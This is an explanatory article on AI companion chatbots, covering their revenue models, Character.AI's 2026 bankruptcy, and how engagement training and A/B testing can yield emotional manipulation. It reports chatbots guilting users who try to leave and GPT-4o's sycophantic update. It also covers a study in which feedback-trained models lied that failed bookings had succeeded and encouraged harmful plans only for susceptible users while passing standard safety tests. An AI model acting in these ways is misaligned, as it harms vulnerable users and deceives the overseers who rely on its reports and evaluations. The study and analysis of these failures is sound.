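# Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions and the Regulation of Relationship Quality

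## AI companions and how they make money

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship. People talk to companions as friends, romantic partners or confidants, sometimes every day for months. The best-known products include Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, but people also form these relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Many of the companies behind these services earn more when users stay longer. Critics argue that this gives the companies a reason to build chatbots that play on users' feelings, and lawmakers began to write rules after several deaths led to litigation. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reports that Australia, California and New York all introduced enforceable rules between August and November 2025. A law can forbid a chatbot to send a particular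 kind of message, but it is harder to say whether a law can also govern the quality of a relationship that builds up over thousands of messages, and the answer depends partly on what the companies are selling.

### The products and their users

Developers usually start from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. They retrain it and give it standing instructions so that it plays a consistent character. Replika offers each user a single companion to name and shape. Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets users create characters and publish them for other people to talk to, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz also offer catalogues of characters.

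A few features make people return to a chatbot. It keeps the same persona from day to day, stores personal details and brings them up later, and expresses affection. Many products add a voice or a customisable avatar, some allow romantic or sexual roleplay, and some send unprompted messages. These features work best in combination. Noé Campo, who runs a small companion site called Seewa AI from Paris, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism about an automated system that emails users who have been silent for several days (*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy*, 2026). Its sample message, "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?", combines affection, memory and unprompted contact.

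Most AI companionship takes place on general-purpose assistants that were not marketed as companions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the best figures, from a survey of 2,028 UK adults chosen to match the census and conducted before a four-week trial. A third of the adults (33%) had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous twelve months, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI accounted for 68% and dedicated companions for 5%. The 68% must be a share of the people who had used AI in this way, since it is larger than 33%, and the 5% presumably is too. If so, about 22% of all UK adults had turned to a general-purpose assistant for company or support, and fewer than 2% to a dedicated companion. Younger people were more likely to have used AI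 in this way, and heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others.

Other estimates are much higher. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of companion use by up to 70% of American teenagers, and the Bureau cites a 2025 survey by the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation, in which four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had used an AI companion. Age explains some of the gap, but differing definitions probably explain more. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for advice after an argument may count as a user in one survey but not in another. The weekly and daily figures better indicate how many people have anything like a relationship with an AI.

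Estimates of the industry's size are just as loose. The Bureau reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put the UK sector's revenue at about £1.3 billion in 2024, and that a linked analysis of 110 companion sites estimated 46 to 91 million visits a month from the UK. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts companion apps' mobile revenue at only $150 million in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would take in about $600 million a year, well under half the sum attributed to the UK alone two years earlier, so the two estimates must measure different things. The growth is easier to believe than either total. Mobile revenue was more than 12 times its level in the first quarter of 2023.

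### Why people respond to a program

Users mostly know they are talking to software, but they respond socially anyway. This is called the Eliza effect, after ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published at MIT in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program for months but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

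Psychologists have two accounts of what happens in such cases, which Fraser and colleagues treat as complementary. According to the Media Equation, language, interactivity and a recognisable social role are enough to trigger social responses automatically, whatever the person believes about the machine. According to the Media Evocation account, the same cues can also make people reflect on what sort of thing they are talking to. Someone can therefore feel comforted by a companion while wondering what it is. Modern companions supply these cues continuously, whereas ELIZA supplied only limited cues and retained nothing after a session ended.

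None of this requires the user to be lonely or unwell. Fraser and colleagues review research finding that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and that a tendency to see human qualities in things and a readiness for imaginative play matter more. Many people start with a practical task and drift into conversation. People have long sustained strong bonds through letters and telephone calls alone, and victims of "catfishing" fall in love with correspondents who do not exist. Companions often supplement human relationships during stress or loss without replacing them. Because the companies are serving an ordinary human disposition, their potential market is very large.

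### Subscriptions, purchases and advertising

Companion companies make money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Subscriptions are usually offered on top of a free version. Character.AI has charged $9.99 a month for premium features such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Seewa AI allows ten free messages a day and then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. A rival site, HereHaven, leaves free messages unlimited but gives paying users longer replies and more personas. In-app purchases are one-off payments for extras. Advertising brings in money from people who never pay.

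Four measures connect what users do to what a company earns. Session length is the time a user spends in one sitting. Retention is the share of users who are still active after a set period, such as 30 days. Churn is the share who leave or cancel in a given period. Lifetime value is the total a company expects to make from a customer before they leave. If churn is constant, the average stay is one divided by the churn rate, so a service that loses 10% of its subscribers each month keeps a subscriber for ten months on average.

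A hypothetical service charges $10 a month and spends 4 cents on computing for each hour of chat. One subscriber chats for an hour a day. Another chats for eight hours a day and is much less likely to cancel because they are far more attached.

| | One hour a day | Eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription per month | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Computing per month | $1.20 | $9.60 |
| Left over per month | $8.80 | $0.40 |
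| Monthly churn | 10% | 2% |
| Average stay | 10 months | 50 months |
| Lifetime value | $88 | $20 |

The eight-hour user stays five times as long as the lighter user but is worth less than a quarter as much. Companions differ from social networks in this respect, because an extra hour of scrolling costs a social network very little. If the company halves the lighter user's churn to 5%, that user's lifetime value doubles to $176 without any extra chat. Under a flat subscription, then, the company profits from users' reluctance to leave but loses a little on every hour of conversation. Advertising changes this because each hour also brings in revenue. If advertisers pay more than 4 cents for an hour of attention, the eight-hour user becomes the company's most valuable customer.

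Developers describe both pressures. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," Campo told the Bureau. Minh Luong, who built and later sold the companion platform OpenCharacter, said the impetus was to "just maximise engagement". Luong's average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. The two remarks are compatible because free use only costs the company money unless it leads to a subscription or an advertisement.

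### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI's then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it had 20 million monthly users who spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. That was close to YouTube's 84 minutes and ahead of Instagram's 70. By October 2026 the company was reporting about 12 million monthly users and 120 minutes a day. If the two pairs of figures are comparable, the audience had shrunk by 40% while the total time spent chatting had fallen by only 10%. They may not be comparable, because the company spent several months from October 2025 restricting and then ending open-ended chat for under-18s. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, points out that the newer figures could date from before or after that change.

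Character.AI, whose legal name is Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Under American law, this lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Its new chief executive, Colin Adams, set out the finances in a sworn declaration. According to Rijo's account of that document, revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, with about $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. The company was losing $8–9 million a month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and $56.1 million in total from January to August 2026. The 2026 total averages $7 million a month, which is more than Character.AI took in during its best month for revenue, before paying salaries or lawyers.

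Twelve million people chatting for two hours a day would total about 720 million hours a month. On that estimate, computing cost about one cent an hour and revenue was about three quarters of a cent. (If people chatted less than the company stated, both figures would be higher, but their ratio would be the same.) At one cent an hour, a $9.99 subscription pays for roughly 1,000 hours of chat, more than there are in a month. Voice calls and larger models presumably cost more than the average, but the shortfall probably came from free users rather than from subscribers who chatted all day. If every subscriber paid the full $9.99, the company had about 280,000 subscribers, or one for every 40-odd monthly users, and advertising did not cover the cost of the rest.

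To raise revenue, the company launched advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. To cut costs, it tightened usage limits and moved users to cheaper models, according to *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened* (Landymore, 2026). Its users spend two hours a day with the product, and the company was, in effect, losing money on that use.

Accounts differ on how much of Character.AI's failure was economic. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also described its business in its filings as unsustainable even without the legal costs, and its computing bill supports this. Koebler's title overstates the case,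 though, because advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months while computing costs fell. Some competitors also run their businesses differently. *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that Replika earns more per user by relying on subscriptions, and that Chai brings in about $40 million a year partly by running smaller, cheaper models. Character.AI's case is therefore good evidence that long conversations do not cover their own costs, but it does little to show that companions cannot make money.

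In the sale that followed, Disney made the opening bid, $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. That left the app without a buyer and its characters facing closure. On 14 November the company chose an initial bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed the day before and offered $10 million. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the assets included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and that the proposed terms placed no limits on how the buyer could use or resell the conversations.

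At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won its licence at $20 million, according to the Character.AI Team (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would transfer, and that adults' chat histories would move with the platform so that people could continue with their characters uninterrupted. The winning bid was about $2.70 per monthly user. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. As of 6 December, both sales still awaited court approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

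## How training and testing for engagement can produce manipulation

Companion companies gain when users are reluctant to leave, but that incentive alone does not explain how a chatbot comes to produce manipulative replies. Suppose a user types "goodnight" and the companion answers that it will be lonely. Staff may have scripted the reply, or training may have rewarded replies like it. The company may have kept this version of the chatbot because a test showed that users stayed longer with it. The underlying language model may also have learned the behavior from love stories in its training data. These causes need different remedies, and only some of them imply that anyone at the company wanted the result.

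### Four routes from incentive to behaviour

The simplest route is for staff to write a clingy persona, which may take only one line in the chatbot's standing instructions telling it to act hurt when the user leaves. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, hypothesise that companion companies embed tactics like this when users leave because their revenue depends on keeping them. Staff can also produce behaviour they didn't ask for. For example, a company that asks only for warmth might also get flattery. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on plain questions, and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief.

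A company can train its model on signals from users, such as replies, thumbs-up ratings or return visits, without specifying what the chatbot should say. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to send the kinds of messages that produced those signals, including messages that did so by making people feel guilty.

A/B testing applies a similar kind of selection to whole versions of a product. A company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users, compares the groups on some measure and keeps the winner. Engineers may have built the winning version to be better at coding, and its clinginess may be a side effect that nobody looked for.

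A language model can learn manipulative behaviour without any commercial optimisation, by imitating the human text it is trained on, which is full of jealous lovers and needy friends. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists training data that expresses a trait as a possible cause, separate from engagement objectives and commercial incentives, although it presents all its causal links as hypotheses. In 2023, Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. In long conversations the chatbot made threats, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Imitation is a likely cause, because this behaviour had no obvious benefit for a search engine.

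### Chai's reward model

In practice the routes combine. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, tried to make a chatbot that people would keep talking to. The account is unusually frank, and the method is easy to follow, though the models are long obsolete.

The company started with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Standard conversational data had produced "bland and uninteresting responses". The company had therefore chosen dramatic fiction as the material to imitate before it used any data on user behaviour.

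They then needed to measure how engaging each reply was. Paying people to rate replies is slow, so the researchers based the ratings on users' behaviour. In the main scheme, they labelled a reply 1 if the user went on to send at least *K* more messages, and 0 otherwise. Setting *K* at 2 worked best. They also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply.

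With these labels they trained a second, smaller program called a reward model. It reads the recent conversation and a candidate reply, and estimates how likely that reply is to earn a 1:

*R*(reply) = *P*(label = 1 | reply, conversation so far)

The full dataset held 50 million partial conversations. On the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-*N* sampling (here *N* = 4), changes which replies people see without altering the language model that drafts them.

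A user might write that they should go to bed. Three of the four draft replies say goodnight, and the fourth hints at a secret. Most past users who got a goodnight stopped typing, while most who got a hint asked what the secret was. The reward model therefore scores the hint highest, and the user sees that reply. This can happen without anyone at the company writing the tactic or knowing about it. The label records only that the person kept typing, so a reply that made them anxious counts the same as one they enjoyed.

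The researchers measured success by retention after 30 days and by mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. They compared three reward models on separate groups of new users. The figures below are changes relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
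| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The headline result is the 30.3% rise in retention, but the first two rows are more interesting. Rewarding longer conversations made them longer, but it raised retention only half as much as rewarding replies that users did not reject. A company that charges a flat subscription gains more from keeping users than from longer use, so its better target was also the one closer to ordinary satisfaction. Engagement optimisation therefore need not be exploitative. Irvine and colleagues showed that the method keeps users, but not how, and they did not check whether the winning replies were manipulative.

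### How optimisation magnifies a bias

Best-of-*N* sampling can make clingy replies more common, but only if the language model already drafts some from imitating its training text. If one draft in ten is clingy and the reward model always scores clingy drafts highest, the user sees a clingy reply whenever at least one draft is clingy. With four drafts, that is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time, and with 16 drafts it is 81%. The rate stays at 10% if clinginess doesn't affect the reward model's scores, and at zero if the language model never drafts a clingy reply.

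Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition under which selecting replies by reward makes an unwanted trait more common. Let *g* be 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it does not, and let *U* be the reply's rank by reward among the model's own drafts, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-*N* sampling, which generates *N* drafts and keeps the one with the highest reward, changes the trait's frequency by *N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1)). The covariance is positive, and the trait becomes more common, when the trait is over-represented among the highest-scoring drafts. A similar rule holds for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model itself towards replies with a higher reward.

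Researchers have traced sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, to the people whose judgements train the reward model. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference and optimisation then amplifies it. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement over correction. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

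Models do not automatically adopt users' tastes, however. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers then used a preference model (a reward model trained on people's choices), which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 test prompts designed to draw out the problem. The share of harmful replies barely changed. Rewarding other qualities as well can apparently stop users' bias from growing, although in this case the preference model did not reduce the problem.

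In the same study, ratings fell well below average in conversations where users had already acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its value judgements, and often regretted it. This suggests that a thumbs-up given before users experience the consequences is a poor guide to what they will think later.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

The most worrying experiment on this subject comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions, with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

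Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In the therapy setting, the model encouraged drug use, violence or theft when the simulated user wanted encouragement. In the booking setting, where a hidden error made every booking fail, the model told users that their bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful replies. They wrote these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent people who rated good advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from context and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the background descriptions did not mention gullibility.

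This kind of targeting is hard to detect. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved scores on these tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and started talking users out of booking at all.

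The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad behaviour, so it does not measure how often this happens in commercial products. It does show that a company could seriously harm a small minority of users while its averages looked fine. The researchers reasonably argue that the result matters as long as a few real users give this kind of feedback.

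In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences. In their social media setting, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The best test on real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They then trained a language model partly on that reward and ran a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

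The most heavily optimised version received 28% more hearts, but hearts were rare, so this was a rise from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand replies. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model's tone became bubblier and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also became less likely to prolong conversations. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, sometimes in conversations the user did not want to end. Training on hearts had this effect because users tend to put hearts on friendly closing messages.

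Chai's training signal rewarded replies that kept people typing, while Meta's rewarded replies that people liked as they left. Both companies wanted users to come back. Han and colleagues chose hearts as Meta's signal partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. The signal therefore matters at least as much as the motive behind it, and knowing that a company optimises for engagement is not enough to predict what its chatbot will do. Han and colleagues did not report whether their model treated susceptible users differently, so the most alarming finding of Williams and colleagues has still not been tested on real people.

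### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that training and A/B testing can fail together. In April 2025, the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Among other changes, the update improved the use of memory, included fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

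Engineers produced many candidate versions and tried a handful on some users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Its results also looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release.

The dissent came from people who had talked to the model. OpenAI's Model Behavior team looks after ChatGPT's tone and had helped give it a warm, friendly voice, but a member of the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user too much. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so the objection rested on judgement, and the company relied on the favourable numbers instead.

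The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. OpenAI later described more serious problems, saying the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about a day.

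OpenAI initially assessed that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces on OpenAI's user forum, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had just added thumbs-up ratings to training, and it also lists them among the measures it uses in A/B tests. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will produce more of it, and the result will look like an improvement in tests that use the same ratings.

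After the withdrawal, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced it as the default in August 2025, validated users less, and some complained that it felt cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had meanwhile promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, a promise that matters most when the company is also trying to meet a usage target.

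### What a short test misses

A company can misread a test even if it cares about nothing except the number of messages. In an invented example, a plain goodbye from the chatbot yields 0.2 further messages on average, because a few users add a last word. A hook, such as the promise of a secret, yields 3. But the hook irritates some users so much that they never come back, and each of them would have sent another 200 messages. If *p* is the share of users driven away, the hook's net gain per goodbye is

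3 − 0.2 − 200*p* = 2.8 − 200*p*

The hook pays as long as *p* is below 2.8 ÷ 200, or 1.4%. (Under a flat subscription, where extra messages earn nothing, the threshold would be lower.)

Suppose that hooks actually drive away 3% of users, and the company tries each version on 10,000 users for one day. It counts 2,000 further messages after the plain goodbyes and 30,000 after the hooks, so the hook seems to be successful. But the hook has also driven away 300 people who would have sent 60,000 messages, which leaves the company 32,000 messages worse off. A one-day test doesn't show this loss because users who have left for good can't yet be distinguished from those who have stopped for the night.

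Real tests can have the same flaw. Irvine and colleagues usually compared conversation length over twelve hours, and ran a 30-day retention test only if a new reward model beat the previous best. A model that kept people coming back for months without lengthening their chats could have failed the twelve-hour test.

Longer tests would correct the company's calculation, but they protect users only from tactics that annoy them. If a tactic works so smoothly that nobody resents it, or if people become so attached that they cannot bring themselves to leave, *p* is close to zero and the tactic benefits the company however long the test runs.

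### What outsiders can infer about intent

People outside the company can see only the chatbot's behaviour, but that is enough to establish that a pattern exists. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, uses a grading model to look for cliffhangers, attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away, invitations to return and similar hooks. The grader must ignore all of these if the user asked for a companion. This exception shows how much depends on context, since a sentence that would be a fault in a homework helper can be the advertised product on a companion app.

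Outsiders can also measure whether a behaviour is associated with longer use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Romance may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed are also more likely to turn romantic. Either could happen without a company planning it.

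It is harder to infer a company's purpose from its chatbot's behaviour. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, with about 47,000 turns of conversation from Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward that would best explain a system's observed choices. They call the result an "effective reward" and say that it cannot show what the company trained for. Replika often answered distress with follow-up questions, which Chu and colleagues regard as good support but a critic could regard as a way to keep people typing. Their Character.AI conversations involved 112 different characters, some of them created by users, so a possessive character on that service may have nothing to do with the company's staff or its training.

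The same caution applies to the finding by De Freitas and colleagues that popular companion apps answered more than a third of goodbyes with emotional manipulation. Deliberate design is plausible because the companies had a motive and the pattern was common, but training on replies, careless A/B testing or imitation of fiction could each have produced it too. If one app lets people leave politely and another does not, the comparison shows that the manipulation was avoidable, but not what caused it. Even a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of the cause. Williams and colleagues found that their models' reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and they warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

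Internal records could settle much more by showing what instructions staff wrote, which signals they rewarded, which measures decided each test, and whether anyone objected. The GPT-4o story is public only because OpenAI published an account and more than 40 current and former employees talked to reporters. Nothing in it suggests that anyone intended the model to flatter users, but staff did warn that something was wrong. OpenAI employees had argued about emotional manipulation as early as 2020, when Replika was running on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

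Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, but it is easier to establish that a company knew about a behaviour than that it intended it. An outside audit cannot show why a chatbot discourages users from leaving, but once the company has seen the audit, it can no longer claim not to know. If the behaviour continues a year later, the company has at least chosen to accept it.

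## What makes an emotional appeal manipulative

An audit can show that a chatbot discourages people from leaving, but whether this counts as manipulation depends on what the word means. Emotional manipulation is, roughly, influence through emotion that works by pressuring people, tricking them or exploiting their weaknesses. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters and why. The choice matters in practice because, as Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, designers who think manipulation is always hidden will look for quite different things from designers who think it is a kind of social pressure.

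Five cases separate the accounts. In each, the user is an adult who knows that the companion is software.

- The farewell: the user says goodnight and the companion replies, "I'll miss you."
- The hook: the companion replies, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", though it has nothing in particular to say.
- The plea: the companion replies, "please don't leave, I need you."
- The crisis: the user is close to suicide. The companion has alerted the emergency services without saying so, and it keeps the user talking about their sister until help arrives.
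- The jealous persona: the user asked for a jealous partner. The character sulks when the user mentions friends, but lets them go when they want to stop.

The wording of the hook and the plea comes from replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected from real companion apps.

### Four accounts and their counterexamples

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the manipulator affects someone in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes this view as especially influential. Their definition covers the hook, because the user doesn't know that the promised news is a pretext, but not the plea, which the user can plainly see.

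An open guilt trip is the best counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing, and Janice may know exactly what he is doing, but it still seems natural to say that he manipulated her.

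Klenk adds an objection that doesn't rest on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it. Whether Mike manipulated Janice would then depend on how alert she was, and the easy remedy would be to teach people like Janice to spot the tactic while leaving people like Mike alone. By the same logic, a company could excuse a clingy chatbot by warning users about this behavior.

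*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defends hiddenness as a criterion for manipulation by classifying open influence as persuasion if people agree to it and coercion if they don't. Neither label fits a user who stays up because a chatbot begged, since the user could have closed the app at any moment and the begging gave them no good reason to stay. Computer scientists still rely on hiddenness, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats hiddenness as a good proxy that sometimes backfires.

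Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means that it produces behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, and none of the five companions does that. If bypassing reason includes every non-rational influence, the condition is far too broad. It would make graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview manipulative, to use two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

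A more workable version defines manipulation as making someone's reasoning worse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses a definition of this kind, in which a manipulator deliberately gets round or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The hook and the plea both qualify. The crisis companion probably doesn't, because the delay may give the user a chance to think more clearly. This version has trouble with manipulation that helps people act on their own good judgement. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, feels tempted to go back, and stays away only because a friend plays on her emotions. Her friend has manipulated her, even though she ends up doing what she had good reason to do.

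Robert Noggle gives a more specific account. He argues that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards, such as that a belief should be true and an emotion should fit the situation, and that manipulators try to make another person's mental states fall short of them. Iago does this to Othello, and the plea does it by inviting guilt about abandoning a program that needs nobody. The farewell is harder to judge. "I'll miss you" is false if taken literally, but it is also a courtesy, and a user who understands it that way forms no false belief.

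Noggle's account has difficulty classifying nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail as manipulation. If a man sincerely threatens to end a friendship unless his friend does what he wants, her belief is true and her worry is fitting. Philosophers also disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's original 1996 version uses the influencer's own standards. Mike thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so on that version he isn't manipulating her. A language model may have no view about what its user ought to feel, which is a good reason to use objective standards for chatbots.

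Pressure-based accounts explain the cases that Noggle's misses. On these accounts, a manipulator attaches a penalty to refusing, but one small enough that the target could still refuse. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to keep the relationship friendly. The plea works the same way, since leaving means brushing off someone who seems to be begging.

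Trickery is the counterexample here, because it can manipulate someone without pressure. Iago, for example, drops a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello. A user who leaves despite the hook misses only the answer to a question. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept the counterexample and say only that pressure is one way to manipulate someone.

Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery or pressure, which covers the cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. His account of pressure fits a user who has decided to go to bed and still thinks that is right, but stays up because a chatbot begged. It is less clear that all pressure works this way, since the patient who humours an irritable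 doctor may have weighed the options well.

### Whether a chatbot needs intent

These accounts were developed to explain manipulation by humans, who have intentions. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as one in which the manipulator intentionally influences the other person's attitudes, but a language model may have no intentions. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) argues that human-like qualities often arise in companions without deliberate design, and that developers may not be able to control these qualities fully.

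Requiring conscious intent is too strict even for people. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts are a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Marcia Baron argues that wanting a result and being reckless about how one gets it is enough for manipulation.

For chatbots, a regulator could look instead at the designer's aims, at the process that produced the behaviour, or only at the effect on the user. The designer's aims settle the matter if staff wrote the plea to stop people leaving. If nobody planned it, Klenk's account may still apply. Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence, which has two conditions:

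1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person might have for doing so.

Chai's main training scheme comes close to a pure example of manipulation on Klenk's account, because it rewarded replies that kept users typing, whatever their reason for staying. The account's drawback is its breadth. Klenk accepts that parents who get small children to behave without appealing to reasons are manipulating them, though he suspects that this is often permissible. The crisis companion is also manipulative on this account if its makers cared only about keeping the user talking.

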